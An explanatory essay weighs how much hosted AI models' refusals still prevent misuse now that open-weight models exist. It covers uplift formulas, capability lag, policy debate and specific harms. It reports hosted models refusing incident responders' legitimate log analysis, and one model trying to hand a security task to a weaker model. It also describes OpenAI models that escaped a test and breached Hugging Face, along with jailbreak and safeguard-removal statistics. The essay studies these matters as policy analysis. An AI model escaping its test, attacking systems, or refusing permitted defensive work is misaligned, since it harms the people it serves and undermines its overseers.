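# Which AI misuse can be done with open-weight models, and where hosted models' refusals still matter

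## What it takes for an open-weight model to replace a hosted one

A large language model answers questions, writes text and code, and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer. Its abilities depend on its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so every developer has to decide who gets a copy.

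OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. People use these hosted models, often called closed models, through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send requests. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, publish weights for download. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes such an open-weight model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, though a misuser needs only the weights.

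Open-weight and hosted models can both help someone write a phishing email, break into a network or plan an attack. Companies that host models train them to refuse such requests, but the same person could download a capable open-weight model instead, so people disagree about how much those refusals still prevent. The answer may well be different for harassment than for laboratory work with pathogens.

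### What a provider gives up at the download

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights. A classifier is a separate filter that the provider runs on prompts or answers to block harmful exchanges. Providers also monitor use for abuse and ban accounts. Some offer a capability only to vetted users, which is called trusted access. "Safeguards" covers all of these. Developers layer them so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth.

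The refusal is the only one of these layers that comes with the weights. The others depend on a provider between the user and the model. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer receives no prompts to filter and has no account to close. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can trivially disable it. Some people run open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that rents out models on its own machines. That company could also apply filters and ban users, but users don't have to choose a company that does.

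A developer also cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, it released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when the paper came out, and OpenAI could not withdraw or change those copies.

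Casper and colleagues estimate that removing a model's refusals may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model was built to resist it. Most people who want an altered model don't have to do this themselves, because others share theirs. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a large public site for distributing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer.

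*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the site's total as about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November, so the tagged models make up roughly one in 500. The tags give little indication of danger, because they do not separate weak old models from strong new ones (though Stokel-Walker found altered copies of recent flagship models on the site), and uploaders who want to stay unnoticed can leave the tag off. Removing refusals also does not prove bad intent. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, which is a narrower category than models that no longer refuse. In early October it took down one altered model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking, while others with similar advertising stayed up. The count does show that altered models are available, so a person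 whom a hosted model turns away needs the skill to find and run one, but not the skill to alter one.

Casper and colleagues set out sixteen unsolved technical problems in building protections that still work after users download an open-weight model, and their survey of existing work is fairly discouraging about refusals. Training methods meant to make safeguards hard to undo have repeatedly failed when outside testers tried to undo them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has worked better. Filtering out whole fields of science seems to leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, but filtering out examples of bad behaviour does not make refusals last. Even filtering out knowledge has had mixed results, since one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may still work with it once the user supplies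 the relevant document. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to undo its safeguards before release.

It is safest to assume that a determined user can get an open-weight model to comply with any request. How much the model helps them then depends on what it is able to do.

### How much help a safeguard removes

The usual measure of a model's contribution to misuse is uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than with search engines, books and other people. It is the right way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but the comparison must also include other models when judging whether a safeguard does any good.

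Take one task and one person, and put all the help they could get on a single scale. Let C be the help that the best hosted model would give if it had no safeguards. Let A be the help from the best alternative, whichever that happens to be: an open-weight model, a hosted model with laxer rules, a search engine, an acquaintance who knows the subject. Let p be the chance that the person gets past the safeguard. With no safeguard, the person gets C. With one, they get C with probability p and otherwise fall back on A, which gives them pC + (1 − p)A on average. The difference is what the safeguard takes away:

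C − [pC + (1 − p)A] = (1 − p)(C − A)

The first factor is the quality of the safeguard and the second is the lead of the hosted model over everything else. Because they multiply, a provider cannot make up for a missing lead with a better filter. If A is as large as C, the person has a full substitute, and a perfect filter removes nothing. (If A is larger than C, the person had no reason to use the hosted model in the first place, and the amount removed is again zero.)

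The formula assumes a fairly capable misuser who, if blocked, finds the best alternative and uses it without loss, and who gets the model's full help after getting past the safeguard. People may instead give up or settle for something worse than A. When they do, the safeguard removes more than the formula gives, so the formula's result is best treated as a low estimate.

Evidence on how often people can get past a model's safeguards is patchy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple attempts to get round the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's own Claude models. The study covers only simple attempts, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the *International AI Safety Report* cites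 tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The report gives that figure next to results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, so it may not apply exactly to a person who simply asks for harmful help.

The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of success within ten tries would mean about 7% per try and nearly 90% within thirty. A provider that bans an account after a few suspicious requests therefore lowers p even if its filter gets no better.

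*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, an earlier paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, also combines the difficulty of evasion with a model of the harm. It describes a hypothetical developer that has testers attack its safeguards, estimates the effort that evasion takes, and feeds the estimate into a quantitative "uplift model" to work out how much misuse the safeguards deter. This approach is considerably richer than a single probability, but the short formula shows the alternative, A, explicitly.

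### Thresholds, and how long protection lasts

Some harms increase gradually with the amount of help a person gets. For example, someone who can write abusive messages slightly faster can send slightly more of them. Other harms are closer to all or nothing, because a half-working weapon or a break-in that stalls halfway may achieve nothing. For these harms, the capability threshold T is the level of help above which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person. T is lower for a trained specialist than for a beginner, because the specialist needs less help.

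A safeguard on a hosted model makes a difference to a threshold harm only while A is below T and C is at or above it. In that case, the safeguard cuts the person's chance of getting enough help from certainty to p. If both A and C are below T, no model can give the person enough help, so the refusal prevents nothing. If A is at or above T, the person doesn't need the hosted model.

As an invented example, suppose that on some task the best hosted model would give 80 points of help without safeguards. The best open-weight model gives 60, a laxer hosted model 55, and search engines and acquaintances 30, so C is 80 and A is 60. If the person gets past the hosted model's safeguards one time in five, p is 0.2 and the safeguards remove 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 16 points. Without the open-weight and laxer hosted models, A would be 30 and the same safeguards would remove 0.8 × (80 − 30) = 40 points.

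If the harm needs 70 points, the hosted model is enough but the open-weight model is not, so the safeguard reduces the person's chance of success from certainty to one in five. If the harm needs 50, the safeguard would not affect whether the person could do it, because the open-weight model already gives 60. If it needs 90, neither model would be enough.

Suppose that, in the same example, hosted models improve by 5 points a month and open-weight models follow the same path four months later, which produces the 20-point gap. The hosted model, now at 80, passed the 70-point threshold two months ago, and the open-weight model, now at 60, will pass it in two months. The safeguard therefore works for four months at this threshold, two of which have passed.

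If hosted models reach a threshold T in some month and open-weight models trail by L months, protection at that threshold lasts about L months, however high or low it is. A better filter makes the protection more complete during that time but does not extend it. In the example, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the help the safeguard removes from 16 points to 19. Doubling the lag to eight months, with p still at 0.2, would put the open-weight model at 40. The laxer hosted model, at 55, would then be the best alternative, and the safeguard would remove 0.8 × 25 = 20 points. Without the laxer model, it would remove 32.

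Hosted safeguards still work after L months, as long as hosted models keep their lead. During that time, hosted models always have some abilities that open-weight models lack, and the safeguards protect against misuse of whichever abilities those are at the time.

The window ends early if a hosted competitor with weak safeguards reaches the threshold before any open-weight model does. It may last much longer if open-weight developers filter the relevant science out of their training data or stop publishing their best models. L has to be the lag in the relevant field at the time the threshold is reached, which may differ from the lag on today's general benchmarks.

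### Which version of the hosted model?

Evaluators usually test hosted models for dangerous abilities with the filters switched off, because they want to measure C and a filter that blocked the test questions would hide it. A misuser, however, gets the filtered version. In the invented example, an evaluator would score the hosted model at 80 and the open-weight model at 60. Somebody who relied on the hosted model alone, and got nothing whenever the safeguard held, would average 0.2 × 80 = 16 points from it, while the open-weight model would give them 60 every time.

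A hosted model's score on a dangerous task therefore does not measure how much help the public can get from it, and the most capable model is not necessarily the most useful one to a misuser. Scores with the filters off are still the right input for C, but the difference between them and an open-weight model's score does not measure the extra danger from the hosted model as sold.

General rankings are also inconsistent about whether they rank bare models or deployed systems. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one ranking it uses includes two hosted models "as deployed systems with fallbacks", which is closer to what a customer uses than to the bare model.

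### The general lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated L at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and measured the time back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The four-month figure is the average of those times. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, the group had found an average L of three months.

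The four-month lag assumes a generous rule for ties. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch AI runs to allow for uncertainty in the scores. If its estimated score must be higher than the leader's, the lag is six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, later estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind hosted ones. The estimate uses another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and counts the days since a publicly available hosted model first matched the best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

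Raschka's figures also show that the lag varies. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when the next strong model is released. Releases also differ in how far behind they are. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Ergo 175. A window of protection that starts just after one open-weight release could last noticeably longer than one that starts just before the next.

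Mozilla used a different method, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and estimated that open-weight models lag hosted ones by 4.4 months. It also estimated that, at any given date, hosted models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could.

All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own might be. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. The longer estimate is arguably the better guide to misuse, because a misuser's problem is unlikely to resemble a public test question very closely, but it rests on only eight private benchmarks.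 Second, hosted labs do not always release their best models. This matters less here, because a model the public can't use does not raise C for a misuser.

### Why a general lag does not settle any particular harm

An index averages over many skills, and open-weight models trail by different amounts in each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports a gap of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, and the same caution applies to inferring a model's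 capacity for a particular harm from a general index.

Hosted models have no lead in some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so how far open-weight models lag on coding and reasoning tests is irrelevant to that harm. Conversely, if data filtering does keep a model from learning some branch of science, an open-weight model could match hosted models from a few months earlier at programming but remain years behind them in that branch.

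The lag also depends on the person's equipment, because the best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched leading models within a year. Someone who will not rent computing power, perhaps because renting leaves a record, may face this longer lag.

Finally, even the correct lag for the correct field doesn't show whether the threshold T falls inside the gap between open-weight and hosted models. If a model from two years ago was already good enough for a certain kind of fraud, open-weight models passed T long ago, and the fraud is feasible whether they now trail by three months or ten. If no model is yet good enough for a certain kind of laboratory work, the window in which only hosted models can help with it has not opened. Working out where a harm falls requires evidence about T from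 studies of what people manage to do with a model's help, and for most harms that evidence is much thinner than the evidence from benchmarks.

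## Four views on whether hosted safeguards still matter

People who agree on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones still disagree about refusals. Some think refusals now mostly get in the way of legitimate users, while others think they withhold the most dangerous help for as long as hosted models lead. Others would rather restrict the release of open weights, and some researchers want a separate answer for each kind of harm. Several of the best-known participants hold parts of more than one position.

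In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes R1 as comparable to a hosted model that OpenAI announced at around the same time. Defenders of refusals then had to explain what refusals prevented if an equivalent open-weight model was at most a few months away. Restricting open releases also became harder to argue for without explaining how the restrictions would apply to a company in China.

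### Refusals mostly burden defenders

The best-known example supporting this view is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, the model-distribution site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't require sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

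Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He argued that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, thinks they are the fastest way to get those capabilities to everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

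Refusals also interfere with routine work and scientific research. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how Ng's team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the team's own open-source software for security flaws. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the job to a weaker model, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions researchers who needed a model without filters to simulate human behavior, including toxic speech.

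The Hugging Face case supports only half of this view, though. It shows that a refusal can hurt a defender, but the attacker was not using an open-weight model. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test. The models were running without their usual safeguards, so the attack is, if anything, a reason to keep safeguards on. Hugging Face had already written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

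The two halves of the complaint are also in some tension. If attackers can fully replace a hosted model with an open-weight one, defenders can too, so refusals hinder defenders fairly little. Refusals hinder defenders most where hosted models lead, which is also where they withhold the most from attackers. Hugging Face and Ng's team both eventually finished their work, but they lost time, which matters during an attack, and a smaller organisation might not have had the hardware to run a large model at short notice. The complaint is most convincing for tasks that defenders need and attackers mostly don't, such as working out from a log what an intruder did.

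The providers' remedy is trusted access. TechRadar reported that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme after the breach, but Delangue replied that all defenders need powerful unrestricted models, "not just a few selected ones". When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, it also argued that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams and not be controlled by a few closed-model companies, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen.

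### Safeguards protect whatever hosted models do best

Defenders of hosted safeguards mostly concede that open-weight models will catch up. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says advanced cyber capability will almost certainly become available worldwide, and asks whether democratic societies can first turn a temporary lead into "lasting defensive advantage".

Anthropic's example is its own release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, came out about five months later. Anthropic argues that the restriction served its purpose by giving defenders a head start of those months,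 though a critic could say that it failed within half a year.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "preparation time" and found that it is getting shorter. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for more recent ones. The institute is not hostile to open models, and some of its safety research depends on having the weights, but it worries that publishing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

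The Trump administration also treated hosted safeguards as important in June 2026. Forlini reports that it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a way to bypass Fable's cyber safeguards.

A provider can also see what people attempt. David Stiefel directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. He discussed Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse in the nonprofit's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts it described and used them to improve its defenses. The formula in the previous section leaves out the benefit of seeing these attempts. Even if a misuser could get equal help elsewhere, the provider learns that somebody is asking and may be able to warn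 the authorities.

The size of this benefit is hard to judge because a company can report only the misuse it notices. Refusals may also reduce the benefit, because a person who is refused can move to a model that nobody monitors.

The view also applies only to providers whose safeguards hold. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests of two hosted models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, in which Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies can fix these weaknesses, but until they do, people can misuse these hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a broader limit in *Import AI 465*. Most AI safety policy assumes that a few companies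 control the strong models and can intervene on their own platforms, and he writes that open releases like Kimi K3 "completely change this".

### The open releases are the problem

If a substitute defeats a hosted safeguard, one response is to drop the safeguard and another is to stop supplying the substitute. The second is meant to lower A in the earlier formula, the help available from the best alternative, so that the safeguard removes more help.

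Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues for this. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading hosted models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Papadatos told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a slightly weaker model without safeguards can be the more dangerous one. Papadatos also thinks Delangue overstates how much open models help defenders, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't, and concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe raises a similar worry about private use, imagining criminals who manage teams of hacking agents on their own machines.

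In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, turned this into a proposal for tiered release. Under the proposal, developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and more capable models would face stricter conditions. Some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Without such standards, Özcan and colleagues write, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

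Some prominent figures share the worry but don't draw this conclusion. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that a forthcoming open-weight model, GLM-5.3, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In *The Defender's Window*, he calls for defenders to work faster and does not ask anyone to withhold weights. OpenAI had also signed an open letter from 235 companies supporting open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe".

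Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called it the industry's clearest public skeptic of the most capable open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denies ever having advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted. Iaso (2026) replies in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that this requirement amounts to a ban on open weights.

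Iaso has a point about the most capable models. If a hosted model fails a test, its developer can add a classifier or limit access. The developer of an open-weight model would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability in a way that users can't reverse, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a model without dangerous abilities would pass, so how many models the supposed ban would cover depends on the test's threshold.

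Amodei and the letter's signatories also disagree about who gains from wide access. Amodei accepts that open models widen access and competition, but not that wider access automatically favors defenders, as 李 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*, a Chinese news report on the post.

The practical difficulty is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, as Özcan and colleagues observe. A restriction lowers A only if it binds whoever would otherwise publish the best open-weight model, and at present that is usually a Chinese company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the model's weights for a planned safety evaluation of about two weeks with vetted security partners. This is evidence that Chinese developers can show some restraint, though two weeks adds little to a lag of several months.

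### The answer depends on the harm

The fourth view grew out of dissatisfaction with the evidence. Its main idea is that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University and Mozilla, traces this idea to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a method. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked at organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

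Their method has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist, such as spam filters that catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
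6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They said these six were not necessarily wrong, but could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for faked intimate images, because people could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run the adapted generators on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

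By the earlier formula, an open-weight release that raises the best alternative from A₀ to A₁, both below C, adds (1 − p)(A₁ − A₀) to the help a misuser gets. The hosted safeguard then removes that much less help.

This also shows a weakness in comparing each model with what already exists. Take p = 0.2, as in the earlier invented example, and suppose that six releases each raise the best alternative by 5 points, from 30 to 60. Each release adds only 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they add 24. If some harm needs 50 points, the fourth release makes it feasible.

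Özcan and colleagues make this objection to OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss. OpenAI trained a version of the model to behave maliciously, tested it, and published the weights after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target. Comparing a new model with existing ones is still a sensible way to work out what one release changes, but it can't show whether the total risk has become too high.

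The low rating for flaw-finding, made in 2024, needs redoing because conditions have changed. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and few people expected one to build a working exploit by itself. The rating also depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that attackers would not gain a dramatic advantage as models improved. Trusted access now gives some defenders better access, but refusals deny it to others, as Hugging Face found. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change with models and defenses, so redoing the rating is consistent with their method. They also acknowledged that the method does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

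### Three questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to whether an equal substitute exists, whether blocked users move to it, and what a delay is worth.

The answer to the first question can differ even within one field. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Claude Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored much lower at exploiting hardened software (54.4% against 78.0%). Benchmarks like these measure models working alone, so trials with people would be more persuasive. If people did as well on a dangerous task with the best open-weight model as with the best hosted model with its safeguards off, supporters of hosted refusals would have to stop defending them for that task, at least as a way of withholding help. A large gap would count against the view that refusals are pointless. If the gap were about the same for every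 harm, there would be less reason to assess each one separately.

Evidence on whether blocked users switch to open-weight models is much harder to collect. Hugging Face had a full log of the attacker's actions and still could not tell which model was behind them. Court records and seized computers could show what people did after a refusal. If many gave up, or kept trying on a hosted service where the provider could catch them, safeguards would be worth keeping even where an equal substitute exists. If most switched within a day, refusals would achieve little, and providers would no longer see the misuse. That would strengthen the case for restricting open releases, provided that other developers did not release comparable models instead.

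The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's partners did, protects people only once somebody has fixed them and users have installed the fixes. If most had been fixed before GLM-5.3 arrived, that would support limited release. If most were still open, the head start would have been worth much less, and Papadatos's point about hospitals would apply to Anthropic's strategy as well as Delangue's.

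## Harassment, sexual deepfakes and cloned voices

Substitutes for hosted models should be easiest to find for harms that require little capability. Writing an insult, putting a real person into a sexual image and copying a voice all take much less ability than breaking into a network, so hosted models' refusals should matter least for these harms.

### Abusive text

An abusive message is short, requires no expertise and can hurt even if it is badly written. Most people who want to send one can write it themselves, so even the best hosted model adds little. A model mainly adds volume, variety and other languages, all of which a small open-weight model on a home computer can supply. At an illustrative 20 words a second, it would write a thousand 50-word messages in about 42 minutes. The number of accounts available to the sender would probably limit the campaign long before the supply of text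 did.

A better model would write more fluently, but fluency isn't what limits the harm. Suppose that, on the scale of the earlier invented example, the best hosted model gave 32 points of help with abusive messages and a small open-weight model gave 31. If people got past the hosted model's safeguard one time in five, it would remove 0.8 × (32 − 31) = 0.8 points of help. The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives no protection either, because models from a year or more ago could already write abuse.

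This argument is based on how harassment works, not on a trial with harassers, and it covers only the writing of messages. A model that can search the web for hours might piece together a person's address and employer from scattered posts, and a strong hosted model could well be better at that than a small one run at home. But for writing messages, a full substitute for hosted models exists, so a hosted model's refusal hardly changes the amount of abuse. The platforms that deliver the messages have a better chance of reducing it, because they can filter abuse and ban senders no matter which model wrote the text.

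### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, measured which tools people use to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They collected 41 days of posts, ending on 8 March 2026, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. They identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos made this way, using mostly automated filters. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites.

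Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which models had made the files. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. All three families include models that anyone can download. The researchers left out 2,363 altered photographs because detectors often misclassify them as real.

A detector can be wrong about which model made a file, and it can't show whose computer ran the model. Some of these files may have come from paid websites that run an open-weight model for their customers. Even so, a refusal by OpenAI or Google would not have prevented those files from being made.

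*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied another 4chan board, where hosted models were more prominent in the discussions. It analyzed the text of 282,154 posts from June to November 2025, but no images. Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. People who mentioned Grok were not necessarily using it, and some may have been complaining about it. But three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to generate images independently, and users were less enthusiastic about commercial services.

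Downloadable tools have also been available for several years. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to depict one person. Uploaders had also tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but the "Celebrity" tag alone doesn't prove a sexual purpose, and one person can download many models, so these figures measure availability rather than abuse. Among models from two families that were labelled by hand, 2,083 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women.

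A host can do little about a model after its release. Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan posts about such models in July and August. Cui and colleagues later found that almost all the sexual models shared on the board they studied came through a single archive site. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

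Running these tools takes some effort, and people who can't do it themselves can't rely on forum users to do it for them. Users answered 22.6% of requests on the board that Cui and colleagues studied. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, they answered only 0.4% of 17,702 requests, although the software used to label posts probably missed some replies. People with no technical skill can still pay for a substitute if they look for one. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 commercial "nudify" apps linked on Reddit, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image.

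### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to search for and assess child sexual abuse imagery. In *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts describe open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them offline without moderation or detection. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models for producing this material. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025), a study of similar forums, also describes users discussing software they can install locally and use without cloud services.

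Some forums ban members who try to use hosted image generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine. According to IWF, members worry that a provider could keep their data and trace the activity to them. The risk of being identified seems to matter to these offenders at least as much as refusals do, so a hosted model that never refused might still hold little appeal for them if its provider kept logs.

IWF does not break down its counts by model, so "tool of choice" is its analysts' judgement based on what they see, not a measured share. The counts do show a sudden shift towards video. IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The two-year total of 15,036 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of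 still images fell by about a third in 2025.

IWF's analysts connect the rise to several open-source video models released in 2025, which offenders took up immediately. Commercial video generators were already available in 2024, so the rise would probably have started earlier if offenders could easily have misused them. This suggests that hosted models' safeguards prevented offenders from making realistic video until an open-weight substitute arrived. The evidence is only suggestive, because all video generators improved over the same period and IWF's totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts also record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may miss the most convincing material.

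The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 count is slightly lower than IWF's other figures imply.

A committed offender can therefore use an open-weight model instead, so a hosted model's refusal does little to stop that person. But some offenders are less careful. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received in 2025 about users trying to generate this material with prompts or uploaded images. A hosted service can report such users as well as refuse their requests.

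### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software imitates a person's voice from a recording. A harasser can use it to make a target appear to say something humiliating, or to frighten the target with a familiar voice. Criminals also use it for fraud.

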